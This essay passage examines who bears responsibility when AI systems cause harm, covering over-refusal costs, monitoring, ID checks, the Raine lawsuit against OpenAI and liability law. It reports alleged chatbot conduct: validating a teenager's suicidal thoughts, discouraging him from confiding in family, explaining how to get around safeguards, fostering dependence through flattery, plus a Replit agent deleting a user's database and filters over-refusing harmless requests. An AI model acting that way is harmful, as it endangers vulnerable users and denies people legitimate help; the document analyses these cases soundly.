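Most people affected by these safeguards have done nothing wrong. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version of its filters refused 0.05% of real traffic. Even at that low rate, a service with a billion requests a day would refuse 500,000 of them, most of which would probably be harmless. Someone planning a holiday will hardly ever be refused, but a nurse asking about overdoses or a curl maintainer testing a reported flaw may be refused often. If the maintainer has to use a weaker model after a refusal, the flaw may take longer to fix.

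Removal rules can also lead platforms to delete lawful pictures. The Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, but sets no penalty for a false complaint. A platform with 48 hours to decide has good reason to delete anything doubtful, and someone could use a complaint to suppress a picture they simply dislike. A quick appeal process would reduce this harm without making real victims wait.

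Monitoring reduces everyone's privacy somewhat, because a system has to scan ordinary conversations to find the harmful ones. People tell chatbots about illnesses and marriages, and some will stop if they think an employee might read what they write. Automated checks that show staff only the flagged conversations limit the intrusion. But companies need to keep records to trace offenders later, and a thief or a government could obtain those records.

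Collecting identity documents creates the same kind of risk. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of these users had sent them to prove their age. A service can reduce this risk by having a specialist firm confirm the user's identity and then delete the document, although the user has to trust the firm to delete it.

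A passport check on every chatbot would shut people without documents out of ordinary help with letters or schoolwork, while a fraud gang could buy stolen papers. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and refugees and people fleeing a violent partner may have left theirs behind. It makes more sense to ask for identification only for the few abilities that could do severe damage, and to let an employer or university vouch for someone who can't produce a passport.

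## Who is responsible when a use goes wrong

The two-question test doesn't determine who is to blame. But when a company calls an accident "misuse" in a court filing or press statement, people tend to conclude that the user was at fault, even if the designers could have foreseen the error. The choice of word affects safety because whoever is blamed is usually also given the job of preventing the next accident.

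### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the moral and legal blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its maker at the expense of the nearest human.

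One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Much of the press coverage focused on their errors. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and that they then had to take over at the most difficult moment.

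The fatal Uber crash of 2018 fits the idea only partly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators, and the company had earlier cut the number in each car from two to one. But the operator did have some control, since watching the road was her job, so she may have deserved some of the blame even if she received too much of it.

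A fair judgement therefore depends on what the person could see, stop or undo. Wang and colleagues compare the Replit user, who learned only afterwards that an agent had deleted his database, with a journalist to whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love in 2023. The journalist could close the window. The researchers found each of their 12 kinds of failure at both low and high autonomy, but with more autonomy the harm could spread further or become irreversible. Unlike the Replit user, lawyers who file invented citations can look up every case before signing, so courts are right to hold them responsible.

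### What the Raine family alleges

The best-known legal test of the misuse defence concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The law firm Tyson & Mendes writes that, according to the complaint, he started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

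Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say the complaint alleges that the model GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports an allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. An amended complaint in October 2025 added that the company had relaxed its rules on such conversations in the year before his death.

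### How OpenAI invoked misuse

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to TechSpot, the company attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms of service, which forbid users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. It also cited a term against treating the chatbot's output as a "sole source of truth or factual information".

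OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death* reports that, according to the company, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that he got around its safeguards. The family replies that ChatGPT told him how to get around them. If that is true, the fact that he did so is much weaker evidence of misuse.

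The 100 referrals help both sides, because they show that a safeguard worked many times but also that a distressed teenager kept returning to a conversation the referrals had not ended. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a blog post in which, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, it acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges, so a chatbot that first suggests a helpline may eventually give an answer it shouldn't. This acknowledgment suggests that the failure reflects a general weakness of the product, but it doesn't establish what the company knew in April, which matters for negligence.

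### Where the lawsuits stand

No jury has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Raine's death. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge joined his parents' case with 12 others in January 2026 so that one court could manage them. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

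In another recent case, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he asked whether he should kill himself. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reports his father as saying that the exchanges had convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family's account has not been tested in court either, but if it is accurate, it suggests that the problem persisted after the changes OpenAI made following Raine's death.

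*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how states have also sued the company. Eight state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October, following one by Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also argue that the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion were ways to build dependence. Because these claims concern OpenAI's conduct towards all its customers, the company can less easily defend itself by pointing to any one user's behaviour.

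### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of crisis or unusual attachment in a week's conversations. The company defined the signs, and more than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project. The last column below applies OpenAI's percentages to the 800 million weekly users it reported that month.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
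|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person may appear in more than one row. The figures aren't diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. About 5% of American adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service this large will have many users in crisis. OpenAI also warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could alter the numbers considerably.

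In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied dependence more directly by assigning 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways, such as by text or voice, for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

The Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues analysed also show growing grief over discontinued AI companions, but their software included some posts by mistake. In a check of 50 posts that it had labelled as describing harm from AI, 30% did not describe any.

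### Whether seeking comfort is misuse

According to OpenAI's answer, its terms forbid requests for advice about suicide. Telling a chatbot about a bad day or a divorce doesn't break that rule. The company also trains its models to recognise distress and respond supportively, which suggests it doesn't consider such conversations improper.

Under the two-question test, it is incidental misuse at most when someone seeks comfort from a chatbot and gets it, but gradually withdraws from friends. If someone asks for help with ordinary care and the chatbot encourages self-harm, that is a malfunction. A person who wrongly believes that a chatbot can replace a therapist may be making an accidental error, but a developer can easily predict it. In a survey published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used generative AI for mental health advice, and more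 than 90% of them found it helpful.

People also bring their other health problems to chatbots. Tech Justice Law filed the *Winters Complaint* (2026) for a man who says he lost his career and home because of GPT-4o. The complaint cites OpenAI as saying that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT daily for health guidance. OpenAI's figure in January was about 40 million a day, so the complaint may be quoting a weekly total. Either number makes it very hard to call this use unforeseeable.

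Responsibility is harder to assign when a user keeps asking for dangerous information after being refused. An adult who does this for a novel knowingly breaks a rule and can fairly bear some responsibility. A suicidal teenager who does the same also breaks the rule, but a safeguard against self-harm has to withstand repeated requests, because most of the people who need it won't stop at a refusal.

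### The case for holding users responsible

People who emphasise users' responsibility point out that adults make choices. A chatbot can't verify what someone says about their age or purpose, and a developer could learn more only by watching private conversations closely. Users who have read a clear warning know something about their own situation that the company doesn't. If they can ignore the warning and then make the company pay, they have less reason to be careful.

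Restrictions also affect everyone else. A chatbot that ended every conversation mentioning suicide would cut off people who want to talk about a friend's death, and some who would otherwise talk to nobody. If OpenAI had staff spend ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people in its weekly estimate, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time employees.

These arguments are strongest for competent adults who understood a specific warning and had a real alternative. They are weak when the user is a child or in a crisis, or when the warning was buried in terms of service that hardly anyone reads.

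### The cheapest way to prevent harm

The opposing view comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A related rule, which the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, treats a failure to take a precaution as negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

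Suppose a million people use a coding agent, and each year one in 10,000 loses work worth $2,000 because the agent deletes the wrong folder. The total expected loss is $200,000 a year. The developer could prevent nearly all of it by adding a recycle bin for $50,000. Each user could instead spend an hour a year making backups, but if an hour is worth $20, that would cost $20 million in total. Each user would be spending $20 to prevent an expected loss of 20 cents. The developer should add the recycle bin, and users who don't make these backups aren't careless by Hand's rule.

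The answer changes when the user has better information than the developer. A lawyer can look up a citation in two minutes, while a developer can't easily check every court database in the world. The answer also changes when the user is malicious, because a fraudster could prevent the fraud by not committing it but won't. It is then more useful to ask which of the remaining parties, such as a bank or a chatbot company, can stop the fraud at the lowest cost.

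Calabresi's approach depends on weighing losses that nobody can measure precisely, especially the loss of privacy or of a comforting conversation. It also does little to determine who deserves blame. A company can be best placed to prevent an error that was mostly the user's fault, and a duty to prevent harm doesn't excuse the person who caused it. Courts can divide the damages for a death by percentage, but two people can both be seriously to blame for it.

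### How the law divides the burden

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable even if it was careful, but the injured person has to show that the product was defective. California treats a design as defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

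Misuse is a complete defence to a California product claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. "Unforeseeable" is therefore the most important word in OpenAI's list. A user's foreseeable mistake can still reduce the damages. If a jury sets them at $1 million and finds the user 30% responsible, the company pays $700,000.

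OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. The families would then have to rely on negligence and similar claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered a similar question in a case about the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a companion chatbot. Tech Justice Law, which helped to represent the boy's mother, says the ruling treated the company's language model as a product. The judge decided only whether the case could go ahead, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the design was defective.

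What a company should have foreseen also depends on the kind of harm. In April 2026, another federal judge refused to pause a lawsuit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide. He reasoned, according to the Daily Journal, that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI relies on that difference in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known the attacker's plans. One person's plan to kill strangers is much harder to foresee than that some of hundreds of millions of users will be in distress.

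In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline said he should have read the correct policy on another page of its website. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him because he had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another.

Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still blame the user, and the statute could even make them more tempted to treat that person as a moral crumple zone. In August, according to Techdirt, a federal appeals court similarly held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. That leaves the harder problem of deciding which person.

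The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, addresses user error in more detail. It explicitly covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the recitals, can include the predictable behaviour of children or of people who aren't concentrating. Courts can still reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault.

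### What the public notices

Ordinary people may not see the design decisions that matter under these laws. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, using 24 scenarios based largely on real incidents. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks a fictional chatbot for recipes and gets one that contains nuts. The scenarios covered 12 types of failure, including malicious use and undisclosed use of AI.

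Participants readily recognised failures in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that result from earlier choices about design and release, such as how developers collect data. Many thought users and the public should help deal with the risks, along with governments and companies. Participants came from an online panel and were judging imagined events, so they might react differently to a real loss.

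People who see the wrong answer and the person who believed it, but not the decisions behind the product, will probably blame designers too little. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite give mixed evidence of how much this happens. In one, people mostly blamed developers or users for harm caused by algorithms. In another, Americans assigned significantly more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations.

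### Choosing between a warning and a redesign

James Reason recommended using the substitution test before punishing a worker for an error. Investigators ask whether other people with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, replacing or retraining the worker won't prevent the next accident.

Responsibility for an AI accident depends partly on how often other users make the same mistake. Suppose one employee pastes an agent's access key into a public forum, although the software displayed a plain warning that thousands of colleagues heeded. A reminder to that employee may be enough. If one employee in 20 does it every month, the error is predictable, and the developer should make the key useless outside the company's network. The event and the damage may be identical in both cases, so an investigator who looks only at the latest accident may not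 be able to tell which it was. A developer can tell if it keeps records of near misses.

A message suggesting a helpline is a form of warning, and it will be enough for some people in distress. It is inadequate as the only safeguard when the company knows that its model behaves worse in long conversations. OpenAI has since made changes that don't depend on the user's judgement, including parental controls and newer models. In August 2025 it said that, by its own measurement, GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, which still leaves many poor responses.

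Redesign can also hurt people. Some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. An alert to a parent could endanger a teenager whose parent is violent. Developers can reduce these harms by giving notice before they retire a model and by letting teenagers name another trusted adult to receive alerts.
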